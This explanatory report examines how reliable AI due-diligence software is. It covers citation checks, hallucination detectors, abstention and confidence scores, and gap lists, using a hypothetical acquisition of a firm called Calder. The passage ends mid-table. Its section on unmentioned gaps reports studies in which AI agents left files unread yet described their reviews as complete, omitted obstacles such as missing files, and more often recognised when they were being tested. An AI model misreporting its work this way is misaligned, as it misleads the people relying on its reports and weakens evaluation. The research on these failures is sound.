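Such mistakes are common in longer tests. Sonwalkar, whose DeepFinance benchmark gives agents whole private equity and banking projects, found that leading models "often calculate correctly from the wrong inputs". Handshake AI, another company that tests AI models, had agents work through more than 1,300 simulated emails and build financial models, and sometimes corrected an input late in the task. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed about 11% of tasks, and typical mistakes included citing the wrong data, according to 商傳媒's *頂尖 AI 實測投行初階工作 合格率僅一成難以替代人力* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

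Live formulas help with late corrections because replacing one input updates everything that depends on it, but someone still has to notice that the old figure is out of date. Choosing the right measure of earnings also takes judgement, which arithmetic checks can't replace.

Software can at least make the choice visible. Each record could include the status of its source, such as audited, draft, restated or superseded. For every input that affects the price, the software could list every candidate figure it found and give a reason for its choice. Calder's list would show EBITDA of £6.0 million from one set of 2025 accounts and £6.3 million from another, with the date of each file. An accountant could resolve that conflict in a few minutes by asking the finance director which version is final. Any correction to EBITDA would then carry through to every figure calculated from it.

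## Checking each claim against its source

Even when code copies every figure correctly, a language model usually writes the surrounding text and can use a correct figure in a false sentence. A citation check compares each claim in the draft with the source cited for it. These checks catch many errors, but their results are easy to misread because a citation that is sound in one respect can still be worthless in another.

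### Four questions about a citation

| Question | How Calder's draft could fail | Can ordinary code settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | It cites a market study that nobody wrote | Yes for files in the data room, mostly for web addresses |
| Does the quoted passage appear in the source? | It quotes a sentence that is not in the Ellerby contract | Yes, if the draft quotes word for word |
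| Does the passage support the claim? | It cites the contract's end date as proof that Ellerby will renew | Often for figures and calculations, otherwise no |
| Is it the right source? | It cites the superseded accounts for 2025 | Only if someone has recorded each file's date and status |

A program can check that a document in the data room exists just by finding it in a list of files, and it can check a web page by requesting the address. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked 53,090 web addresses that ten models and research agents had cited. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses led nowhere and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed.

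Rao and colleagues then gave three models an 83-line program that tests web addresses, and had them correct their own citations. The share of broken addresses fell from between 5% and 16% to below 1%, although elsewhere the paper reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses were probably invented. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, mainly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected, so code rather than the model should determine whether a citation stays.

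Calder's draft gives the invented study's title but doesn't say where to find it, and no program can search everything ever published to confirm that the study doesn't exist. The buyer can avoid this search by requiring the software to save a copy of every outside source it cites, and by rejecting any claim whose source has no copy.

Code can also search a source for a quotation, as the legal prototype LEXI does. But an exact quotation can mislead when taken out of context. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, checked passages that two research systems had copied word for word from web pages. The full page didn't support 3.8% of one system's passages and 6.4% of the other's, because the excerpts left out necessary context.

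Beyond figures and calculations, only a person or a language model can judge whether a passage supports a claim, because that depends on meaning. Models can do this well in simple cases. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a system for writing scientific papers. To test error checking, its developers changed some citations to the wrong papers and made some claims stronger than their evidence supported. The numbers stayed the same, so no fixed rule could find the changes. A model found every planted error in all three runs and raised only two false alarms. The test was small, though, and planted errors may be easier to spot than those a model makes by accident.

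A citation can pass an existence check and still point to the wrong source. *BizSage* (2026), a paper on AI for business research, reports that about 40% of one agent's citations to real sources were to work in unrelated fields.

Some tests try to score the quality of sources automatically. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ICBCBench*, a benchmark for financial research agents, multiply a score for the publisher's authority by a factor for recency:

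e^(−0.002 × age in days)

This factor halves about once a year, which makes sense for market news but not for a data room, where a file's age doesn't show whether it is the final version or still in force. If Calder's superseded accounts were three weeks older than the final ones, they would score 96% as high. A lease signed three years ago would score only 11% as high as a new one, even if it was still in force.

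### How FinGround checks an answer

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that checks and corrects answers about company filings. The system searches the filings, then works in four steps.

The checker first splits the answer into claims that it can check separately. "Calder's gross margin fell to 35.8% in 2025 because delivery costs rose" contains a figure, a comparison and a cause. A checker that checked the sentence as a whole might approve it because the figure is right.

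FinGround also sorts the claims into six types, because different types need different checks:

| Type | Example from Calder | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Bank loans are £9.4 million | Compare the value with a table cell |
| Temporal | The Ellerby contract ends in December 2027 | Extract and compare the dates |
| Entity and attribute | The founder is chief executive | Match the name with the role |
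| Comparative | Revenue grew by 6.5% in 2025 | Recalculate the change |
| Regulatory | The Companies Act requires Calder to file accounts | Look up the rule |
| Computational | The gross margin was 35.8% | Rebuild the formula and recalculate |

None of these types covers causes or predictions, so the claim about rising delivery costs doesn't fit, and neither does a claim that Ellerby will renew.

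Next, a model compares each claim with the passages the search returned and picks the evidence for it. In a test on 840 pairs of claims and passages, 88.6% of its matches were right, and it found 85.9% of the correct matches (a combined F1 score of 87.2%). A wrong match can cause errors in later steps. For example, a true claim about 2025 would look false if it were checked against the figure for 2024.

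In the third step, a small model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. "Unverifiable" means the system found no relevant evidence.

A filing may not state a calculated figure, so FinGround recalculates it. It picks a formula from a library of 47 templates, finds the inputs in the tables and allows a difference of 0.5% for rounding. For Calder's gross margin, it would divide 10,831 by 30,250. A template can't be used to choose which one-off items to remove from EBITDA, because that depends on what happened at Calder. On adjusted EBITDA of £5.6 million, the 0.5% tolerance is £28,000, which changes the valuation by £224,000. That is almost half of the £500,000 error that Calder's buyer can accept.

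Finally, the system rewrites the claims that failed. It searches again if necessary, replaces the faulty words and cites a paragraph or table cell. If it finds conflicting figures, such as an original and a restated one, it uses the most recent filing and flags the conflict. Users can have it delete failed claims instead of rewriting them. In a four-week trial, 24 analysts strongly preferred citations that pointed to a single cell, which let them check a figure in seconds instead of minutes.

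### What FinGround catches and misses

To test the detector, Guo and colleagues had financial experts label the claims in 1,200 answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. FinGround found 90.2% of the hallucinated claims, while five other automated methods found between 74% and 79%. 92.7% of the claims FinGround flagged were hallucinated.

The May 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote the answers. The checker's recall fell to 86.8% on answers from Llama 3 70B and 85.2% on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two other models of that period. Nobody has published its recall on answers from the models of late 2026, which probably make fewer mistakes but may make subtler ones.

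FinGround is worse at catching figures that are nearly right. In a test of 50 claims, recall fell to 71.4% when the false value was within 5% of the true one. A 5% error in Calder's adjusted EBITDA would be £280,000, which would change the valuation by £2.24 million. Guo and colleagues recommend that people check every numerical claim where small errors have material consequences.

Rewriting introduced a new mistake in 4.1% of a sample of 300 claims. In one example, the original answer put the improvement in a company's operating margin at 3.2 percentage points. The rewrite changed this to 1.2, but the correct figure was 1.1.

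### Few unsupported claims, many wrong answers

On the FinanceBench questions about company filings, 4.9% of FinGround's claims were unsupported, but only 67.9% of its answers were correct. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step without FinGround's checks, had 22.4% unsupported claims and 65.2% correct answers. FinGround cut unsupported claims by more than three-quarters but raised accuracy by less than three percentage points.

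Part of the gap arises because the 4.9% rate is per claim and the 32% rate is per answer. The answers in FinGround's own test set contain about four claims each. If each claim has an independent 4.9% chance of being unsupported, about 18% of answers will contain at least one unsupported claim. That could account for more than half of the 32% of answers that were wrong.

A claim counts as supported if it agrees with a passage the search returned, but an answer counts as correct only if it agrees with the benchmark's answer. If the search returns Calder's 2024 accounts, a claim based on them can be supported and still give the wrong margin for 2025.

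When FinGround deleted claims that failed the check instead of rewriting them, the rate of unsupported claims stayed at 4.9%, but accuracy fell to 58.4% because deleting a false figure leaves the question unanswered.

### Twenty false claims in Calder's draft

Suppose Calder's draft makes 400 claims and 20 of them are false. At FinGround's rates, the software would catch 18 and miss two:

20 × 0.902 ≈ 18

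Rewriting those 18 would add nearly one new error:

18 × 0.041 ≈ 0.7

The report would then contain an average of 2.7 errors instead of 20. If the errors are independent, it has a 5.5% chance of containing none. That is a large improvement, but it is still far from meeting the error budget for material claims.

The software would also flag some true claims. If it does so at the same rate as in FinGround's test, it will flag six or seven of Calder's 380 true claims. Roughly a fifth of the claims in the test were false, compared with a twentieth of Calder's, so at the same error rates a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. If the software rewrote those claims too, it would introduce about one new error in total. The buyer would do better to have the software flag claims and an accountant correct them. At five minutes each, 25 flagged claims would take about two hours.

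Even these figures may be optimistic. In Guo and colleagues' tests across three benchmarks, 94.7% of the claims that FinGround labelled as supported were accurate. At that rate, 400 supported claims in Calder's report would include about 21 wrong ones. Guo and colleagues also warn that a "supported" claim can repeat an error in its source.

### Misses by type of error

A single recall figure also hides large differences between types of error. PHANTOM, a benchmark built from US company filings, pairs each question with a faithful answer and a hallucinated one. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, used its questions to generate false answers of nine kinds. A separate check confirmed 3,654 of these answers as hallucinated. They then measured how many a detector based on a language model labelled as sound:

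| Type of error | Share missed |
|---|---|
| PHANTOM's original style, mostly misrepresented sources | 46.8% |
| Errors of reasoning | 38.2% |
| Unsupported inferences | 26.4% |
| Wrong names | 17.6% |
| Wrong dates or periods | 11.1% |
| Wrong numbers | 6.8% |
| Invented or misstated rules | 5.3% |

The two remaining categories had miss rates of 28.5% and 23.6%.

At these rates, if all 20 false claims in Calder's draft were wrong numbers, between one and two would go undetected. If ten were wrong numbers and ten were errors of reasoning, between four and five would. The detector was weakest on claims that require interpretation, and simple checks in code can't catch the errors it misses there.

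The detector also missed more of the answers that were furthest from the correct one, and longer source texts did not change its miss rate. FinGround, by contrast, did poorly on figures close to the correct ones, so a buyer can't assume that two detectors have the same weaknesses.

Benchmarks can also contain unintended cues to the correct answer. In PHANTOM's original data, hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0, so a detector could score well just by labeling long answers as hallucinated.

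Chen and colleagues then rewrote the detector's instructions, and its accuracy rose from 80.2% to 95.6%. However, they describe the new detector as judging each answer against the question, the source "and correct answer". Nobody checking Calder's report has the correct answers, so the 95.6% is not reliable evidence of how the detector would perform there. Also, about 89% of the answers in the test were hallucinated, so a detector that flagged every answer would have scored about 89%.

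The original detector's results also have a problem, because the 11.1% miss rate on wrong dates and periods in one table is hard to reconcile with the 100% accuracy on the same category in another.

### Right answers with weak evidence

A model can give the right answer but cite evidence that doesn't show it. *DELISTBENCH* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether a decision to delist a company's securities (remove them from a stock exchange) had been formally announced by the end of 2020. Five models searched the web and submitted their evidence. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, audited the evidence each had submitted for 150 of the 1,200 cases, 750 sets in all.

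| Model's answer | Evidence passed | Evidence failed | Auditor could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, there was an announcement | 52.8% | 7.9% | 39.3% |
| No, there was none | 88.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because a "yes" needed at least partial support from the evidence, while a "no" could pass without any. Human analysts who reviewed 200 of the sets agreed with the auditor on 78% of them. Much of the disagreement was over whether the evidence was good enough to assess. Where both reached a clear verdict, they agreed 89% of the time.

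The most accurate model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, gave some of the worst evidence. It answered correctly in 97.3% of all cases, but only 40.8% of the evidence for its "yes" answers passed and 20.4% failed. DeepSeek V4 Flash was less accurate, at 94.9%, but 72.1% of its evidence passed and none failed. A buyer who chose between them on accuracy alone would pick Gemini and get a report that is harder to check.

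Dates caused the most trouble. Gemini 3.6 Flash recognised 92.8% of the real announcements but gave the exact date for only 46.0%. A delisting involves several dates, including those of the warning, the formal decision, the last day of trading and the removal itself, and models confused them. Calder's contracts carry the same risk, since one page may give the dates of signature, commencement and expiry. If the draft uses the wrong one, its citation will still point to a page containing that date.

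### Audits of AI research reports

Research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, could supply the market section of Calder's report. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, a study from PwC's US technology office, tested the citations of 14 models. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was about the same subject and whether it supported the facts in the claim. These are five of the results:

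| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicked on a few of GPT-5.4's links would find working pages on the right subject and might conclude that the report was well sourced.

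Letting models search more made their citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from two to 150, the share of citations that supported the stated facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of links that worked and of cited pages that were relevant both stayed above 92%. This is probably because models with more pages to combine more often credit a fact to the wrong page.

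These figures come from a language model that failed a citation if the page contradicted the claim, didn't mention the fact or left the matter uncertain. They don't measure the share of false claims, because many unsupported claims are true. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of financial agents, checked claims that had no support in the material an agent had collected. Outside evidence confirmed between 43% and 91% of them, depending on the system. In a diligence report, such a claim still needs a source before anyone can rely on it.

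Memos based on company filings are closer to Calder's case. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 memos about 30 listed companies, using only official documents the researchers supplied. A program extracted 77,272 claims and compared them with the same documents. Before declaring a contradiction, it checked that the evidence concerned the same company, period, measure and accounting basis as the claim. Without that step, a checker might reject a correct quarterly figure because it differs from the annual one.

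The documents contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of each agent's claims, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. OpenAI's Codex made its errors in clusters. If they had been independent, they would have affected about 68% of its memos instead of 37%. Codex's faulty memos contained three contradicted claims on average, compared with about one and a half in the other agents' faulty memos.

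Luo and colleagues also describe mistakes that a loose citation check would miss. Some models took a figure from the right document but the wrong place, for example by swapping two adjacent rows of a table. Others treated operating cash flow and free cash flow as the same thing. For Calder, that confusion could hide the £1.85 million it spent on equipment.

These memos look far better than the research reports that PwC's team tested, mainly because the two studies counted different things. Luo and colleagues supplied the right documents and counted only contradictions. Their program rated only 37% to 47% of the claims as fully supported by the documents, and another 27% to 42% as partially supported.

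The true rate of contradictions may also be higher. Human reviewers confirmed 94% of the 200 contradictions they checked. They also checked claims that the program had marked as verified, but the paper has unfilled placeholders where those results should be, so nobody outside the project can tell how many false claims the program passed.

Hirsch and colleagues traced faulty citations to the step that caused them. In the research systems they studied, some agents summarise web pages, others combine the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator agent directs the rest and assembles the report. Facts and citations can get lost at each handover. Agents that summarised one page at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences, while one that combined several pages made mistakes in 62%.

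In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 85% of the errors in the final reports came from the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. The study covered only 20 research questions, and its automated verdicts matched human ones for 76% of the sentences in a sample of 50.

Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information and passing it original passages instead of another agent's notes together raised the share of properly supported claims by five percentage points. Diligence software can do the same by keeping each claim linked to its source page from the moment it reads that page.

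### What vendors' citation scores measure

A vendor that advertises 95% citation accuracy could mean, for example, that 95% of its citations point to a source that exists, to one that is relevant, or to one that fully supports the claim. Suppose Calder's draft cites the sales ledger for the claim that "Ellerby accounts for 31% of revenue and will renew its contract". The ledger exists, is relevant and confirms the 31%, but it contains nothing about renewal. The citation would count as accurate under the first two meanings but not the third.

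Some published scores use the looser standard. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, includes the instructions given to a model for measuring citation precision. The model is supposed to accept a citation if the source supports "some key points" of the statement, so the Ellerby citation would pass.

The score also depends on which claims it covers. *ICBCBench* divides the number of supported citations by the total number of citations in the report. Claims without a citation aren't counted, so a draft with ten well-supported citations and 390 uncited claims would score 100%. To catch this, a measure has to count every claim that needs a source and treat a missing citation as a failure.

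A good citation score doesn't imply correct answers. On English tasks in *ICBCBench*, OpenAI's o3 deep research scored 74.5 for citations and Jina's DeepSearch scored 46.4. On a separate set of questions with definite answers, each got 37.5% right.

Accuracy can also rise while citation scores stay about the same. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) describes tests by Hebbia, which sells diligence software built on Anthropic's models. With Claude Fable 5, Hebbia's accuracy on questions about financial documents rose by about 20% in relative terms, but "citation match held roughly steady". The article doesn't give the actual scores, so the rise could be from 50% to 60% or from 75% to 90%. It also doesn't define citation match, which might mean citing the same passage as a reference answer.

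For Calder's buyer, the most useful score would be the share of all claims in the report, cited or not, that the right version of the right document fully supports. People would need to judge a sample of the claims by hand, including some that the software had approved, because nobody else is likely to check those.

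## Declining to answer when the evidence is missing

Some questions about Calder have no answer in the data room. When software finds no evidence, it should decline to answer, which researchers call abstention, and report the gap. This prevents false claims, but someone then has to deal with every question the software declines.

### Coverage and error

Suppose the software drafts answers to 400 questions about Calder and gives each a confidence score. The buyer sets a threshold, and the software withholds any answer that scores below it. Coverage is the share of questions it still answers. The results might look like this:

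| Threshold | Answers given | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 100% | 40 | 10% |
| 90% | 320 | 80% | 8 | 2.5% |
| 99% | 200 | 50% | 1 | 0.5% |

Raising the threshold from 0% to 90% removes 32 wrong answers, but also 48 right ones. Raising it further to 99% removes only seven more wrong answers and another 113 right ones.

The confidence scores need to be calibrated, so that about nine in ten answers with 90% confidence are right. They also need to separate right answers from wrong ones. A tool that gave all 400 answers a score of 90% would be perfectly calibrated if 360 of them were right, but no threshold could remove the 40 wrong answers without also removing the 360 right ones.

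Researchers often measure separation by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

### A scoring rule that discourages guessing

Most tests reward guessing because they give no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose a different rule. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

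p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Adding pt to both sides gives p > t, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t.

At t = 0.9, the penalty for an error is 9 points. An answer with a 95% chance of being right scores 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average, while one with an 80% chance loses 1 point on average. At t = 0.99, the penalty is 99 points, so an answer with a 95% chance of being right loses 4 points on average. An answer would need a 99.5% chance of being right to average 0.5 points.

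Under this rule, the 400 answers about Calder would earn these totals:

| Threshold the software uses | Total at t = 0.9 | Total at t = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −3,600 |
| 90% | 240 | −480 |
| 99% | 190 | 100 |

In each column, the best result comes from the threshold that matches t.

Current methods do poorly under such scoring. In the *Nature* experiment by Kalai and his co-authors, having Gemini 3 Pro abstain when its two answers disagreed would raise its score at t = 0.9 from −181 to −20 per 100 questions, still below the zero that a tool would score by declining every question.

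A buyer can choose t by comparing costs. If an accountant can find the right answer for £10 and a wrong one would cost £1,000, the software should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 1%. If a wrong answer would cost £500,000, the limit is one error in 50,000, and no available confidence signal is reliable enough to show that an answer meets that limit.

### Asking the model how sure it is

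The easiest signal to get is the model's own stated confidence, which takes one extra line in the instructions. Sánchez's data-room audit found that models state the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. Sánchez also gave several models a 102-question quiz on charts and tables. Gemini-3.1-Pro's average confidence was 97.8%, but it got only 84% of the answers right. Claude Fable 5 was less confident, at 89.3%, and got 97% right.

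A second method shows the model its own answer, prompts it to label the answer true or false, and measures the probability it assigns to "true". A third uses the probabilities the model assigned to the words of the answer while generating them. Both need access to the model's probabilities as well as its text.

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested these two methods on questions from FinQA and TAT-QA, two benchmarks based on company filings. Each question gave the model an excerpt and asked it to calculate a figure, such as a ratio or a change between years. The models were Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which are small enough for a firm to run on its own computers. The true-or-false question had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.73, and the best of the word-probability scores had 0.59 to 0.71. Both methods are better than chance, but many wrong answers would still get high scores.

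### Asking the same question several times

Software can also ask a question repeatedly and measure how often the answers agree. Wang had each model answer again several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, depending on the model and the benchmark, but measuring it required eight extra answers per question.

Numbers are easy to compare, but "31 December 2027" and "the end of 2027" are different words for the same date. Semantic entropy deals with this by first grouping answers that mean the same thing, usually with the help of a language model. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls in group i, the entropy is

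H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose six of eight answers give December 2027 as the end date of the Ellerby contract and two give December 2026. The entropy of the answers is 0.81 bits. It would be zero if all eight agreed and three bits if all eight differed. The software declines to answer when the entropy is above a limit that the buyer sets.

This works when a model guesses differently each time, but not when it repeats the same mistake. Wang's results on FinQA show how common that is:

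| Model | All eight agree, right | All eight agree, wrong | Answers differ, right | Answers differ, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 19% | 6% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 14% | 10% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 5% | 30% | 35% |

Depending on the model, 15% to 23% of the unanimous answers were wrong. For Qwen3-8B, most of the wrong answers were unanimous. At Calder, an agent that opens the superseded accounts on every attempt will always report EBITDA of £6.3 million, so its answers will have an entropy of zero.

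### Reading the model's internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that predicts from these numbers whether an answer is right. Wang took the activations from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, averaged them over each answer, and fitted the probe to answers that a program had already graded.

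The probes were mainly meant to catch the unanimous errors. Among unanimous answers to FinQA questions, they had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.62 for the best of the signals that are easier to obtain. However, in a small pilot, a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random, untrained weights still scored about 0.63. It must have relied on superficial features of the text, so the benefit of reading a trained model's activations is smaller than a comparison with chance (0.5) suggests.

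If reviewers could check only a fifth of Qwen3-8B's FinQA answers, they would catch 45% of the errors by selecting answers with the probe score, 37% with the true-or-false question, and 20% at random. The probe is therefore useful for deciding what to check first, but more than half of the errors would still go unchecked.

The probe's advantage was largest for wrong calculations and reversed signs, some of which ordinary code would prevent anyway. It was smaller when the model left out a figure it needed, for example because it had read the wrong period. Calder's 38% margin came from this kind of error.

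The method also transfers badly. A probe trained on one benchmark lost 0.07 to 0.16 of AUROC on the other, where it usually did worse than the simpler signals. A buyer would have to train a new probe on marked diligence questions. That requires access to the model's activations, which rules out models that vendors offer only over the internet. Wang didn't test larger models, written answers or models in their reasoning modes.

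The marking was too lenient for diligence. It accepted any figure within 2% of the right one, which would allow an error of up to £112,000 in Calder's adjusted EBITDA, or £896,000 in the valuation. It also accepted some figures that were wrong by a factor of a thousand, although the probe kept its advantage when Wang counted those as errors.

### A guarantee based on past deals

Conformal methods turn any of these scores into a threshold with a statistical guarantee, but they need past reports in which people have checked every claim.

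Suppose the buyer has 99 such reports and the software has scored each claim in them. For each report, the buyer notes the highest score the software gave a false claim, or zero if the report has no false claims. The buyer sorts the 99 numbers from lowest to highest and takes the 95th as the threshold. The software then withholds every claim in Calder's report that scores at or below the threshold.

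Calder's report also has a highest-scoring false claim, though nobody knows its score yet. If Calder is like the earlier deals, that score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore at least a 95% chance that it is no higher than the threshold, in which case the software withholds every false claim and all the remaining claims are true.

This guarantee covers the whole report, and it holds even if errors cluster within a report. With n past reports, however, the method can't guarantee a risk below 1/(n + 1), so a 5% limit requires at least 19 past reports and a 1% limit at least 99.

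The guarantee doesn't limit how much the software withholds. If the scores don't separate true claims from false ones well, the threshold may remove most of the report. The threshold also can't restore a clause that the report omitted. A claim counts as "true" if the people who checked the old reports found no error in it, so any errors they missed weaken the guarantee.

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the old deals and the new one are like draws from the same pool, so any order is as likely as any other. A new deal can break this assumption for the same reasons it can make old test results unreliable. Calder might be the buyer's first manufacturer, or the vendor may have updated the model. The calculation will still produce a threshold, with no warning that the guarantee no longer holds.

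Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over all kinds of deal, so reports on manufacturers could be clean much less often. A separate threshold for manufacturers would solve this, but it requires reports on 19 manufacturers with every claim checked, and few buyers have those.

### How often current models guess

Some newer tests account for abstention. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a multiple-choice test with an option to decline and AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of knowledge and hallucination. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) explains that AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate covers only questions that a model fails to answer correctly. The rate is the share of those questions that the model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer.

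In June 2026, the rate ranged from 28% for GLM-5.2 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro among the five models the post lists. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a Chinese technology article, gives more recent rates of 8% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6 Astra, which had a rate of 50%, so a newer model can be more prone to guessing.

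These rates are easy to misread. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports 4.2% for Carbon on the same benchmark, not 11%. The two figures would be consistent if 4.2% is a share of all the questions and Carbon answers about 62% of them correctly, since 11% of the other 38% is about 4.2%.

A buyer needs to know a model's accuracy as well as its hallucination rate. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59% gives wrong answers to 5.9% of all questions. A model that answers 50% correctly and has a rate of 11% gives wrong answers to 5.5%, but it declines many more questions than the first.

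AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge, but a diligence tool has to notice when a file is missing or a search has failed. 极客公园 cites OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-6.2 Astra made up an answer 23% of the time when the search tool broke down, compared with 7.58% for its predecessor.

### When the software doesn't mention a gap

A model can also skip part of a task without telling the user. Its claims may all be true, but a reader will assume that the model covered everything.

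*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as agents on five file-review tasks, such as vetting mathematical proofs and auditing the security of a billing system. Each set of files was small enough for the agent to read in full, and the agent was told to describe what its review had covered. A program then checked the record of each run and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

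By that lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, the agent's report was misleading, because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Runs that opened every file | Incomplete reviews described as complete | Incomplete reviews that didn't mention the gap |
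|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% |

The researchers also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Telling agents to share the work with other agents increased coverage, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

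Three of the five tasks involved computer code, and another language model judged what each report claimed, so the rates could differ for data rooms. Newer models have not clearly improved. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests these models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. 极客公园 puts the rate of these omissions at 22.28% for GPT-6.2 Astra, up from 11.09% for its predecessor, and at 24.08% for Sol. OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced them.

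The rates in real use could be higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports OpenAI's finding that Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects test results to become more misleading over time.

### Making the gap list a required output

Because models often omit gaps in the evidence unless prompted, a buyer should require a list of them with every report. Code should compile as much of the list as possible, starting from the questions the report must answer and the index of the data room. The program releases the report only when every question has either a cited answer or an entry in the gap list. It also compares the index with the log of what the software read, and adds any skipped file or page to the list. The model can explain entries but isn't able to delete them.

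Part of Calder's list might look like this:

| Open question | What the software found | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Which EBITDA figure for 2025 is final? | £6.0 million in one set of accounts, £6.3 million in another | Ask the finance director |
| Will Ellerby renew its contract? | The contract gives an end date but no plans for renewal | Interview Ellerby |
| Do any unread files contain a change-of-control clause? | 14 of the 3,000 files would not open | Ask the seller for readable copies |
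| How fast is demand for utility pumps growing? | No source that the software could save and cite | Ask the commercial team |

Each entry should also state why the gap exists and whether the software read every file or only ran a search. An agent that runs out of search budget should report that too. In Sánchez's full data room, GPT-5.6-sol ran out of budget and had to answer anyway on 20% of its attempts. It got 44% of those answers right, compared with 88% of its unforced answers.

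The list should rank gaps by how much they could change the price. Otherwise, the Ellerby question may appear below a minor gap, such as a missing parking permit. Even a ranked list will leave out any question that nobody thought to ask.

A buyer can test the list on old deals by removing documents and checking whether the software reports that they are missing. The buyer should also count false gaps, where the software reports evidence as missing even though the file is there. If there are many false gaps, the deal team will waste time asking the seller for documents the team already has.

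## Reasoning from evidence to a judgement about the deal

Calder's report could recommend the wrong price even if every figure is right, every citation supports its claim and the gap list is complete. Someone still has to choose between conflicting documents, decide whether management's forecasts are believable, and work out what each finding means for the deal. AI agents are worse at this than at reading and calculating.

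### Choosing between conflicting sources

The data room gives Calder's EBITDA for 2025 as £6.3 million in one set of accounts and £6.0 million in another. Using the newest file settles many such conflicts, but the newest file may be an unapproved draft. It also matters who wrote each document, what they could have known, and whether both documents measure the same thing. A signed contract normally outranks an email that summarises it, but if the email came later and records an agreed change, a lawyer has to decide whether the change is binding.

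Explaining the difference gives the buyer better evidence than ranking the documents. Suppose the finance director says that the lower figure includes a £0.2 million provision for a customer's unpaid bill and a £0.1 million supplier invoice that the earlier version missed. Together they account for the £0.3 million, and the accountants can look up both in the ledger. If they found only the provision, £0.1 million would remain unexplained, equivalent to £800,000 of the valuation.

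Agents tend to skip the reasoning that connects evidence to a judgement about the deal. Sonwalkar reports that when the files contain conflicting statements from a finance chief and an analyst, agents make little effort to reconcile them.

### Testing management's assumptions

Suppose Calder's managers forecast that revenue will grow by 10% in 2026 and that the gross margin will return to 38%. A citation can prove that they made this forecast, but not that it is realistic. In 2025, revenue grew by 6.5% and the margin fell to 35.8%. The table compares the forecast with a 2026 in which revenue grows by 6.5% again and the margin stays at 35.8%.

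| 2026 | Managers' forecast | Same growth and margin as 2025 |
|---|---|---|
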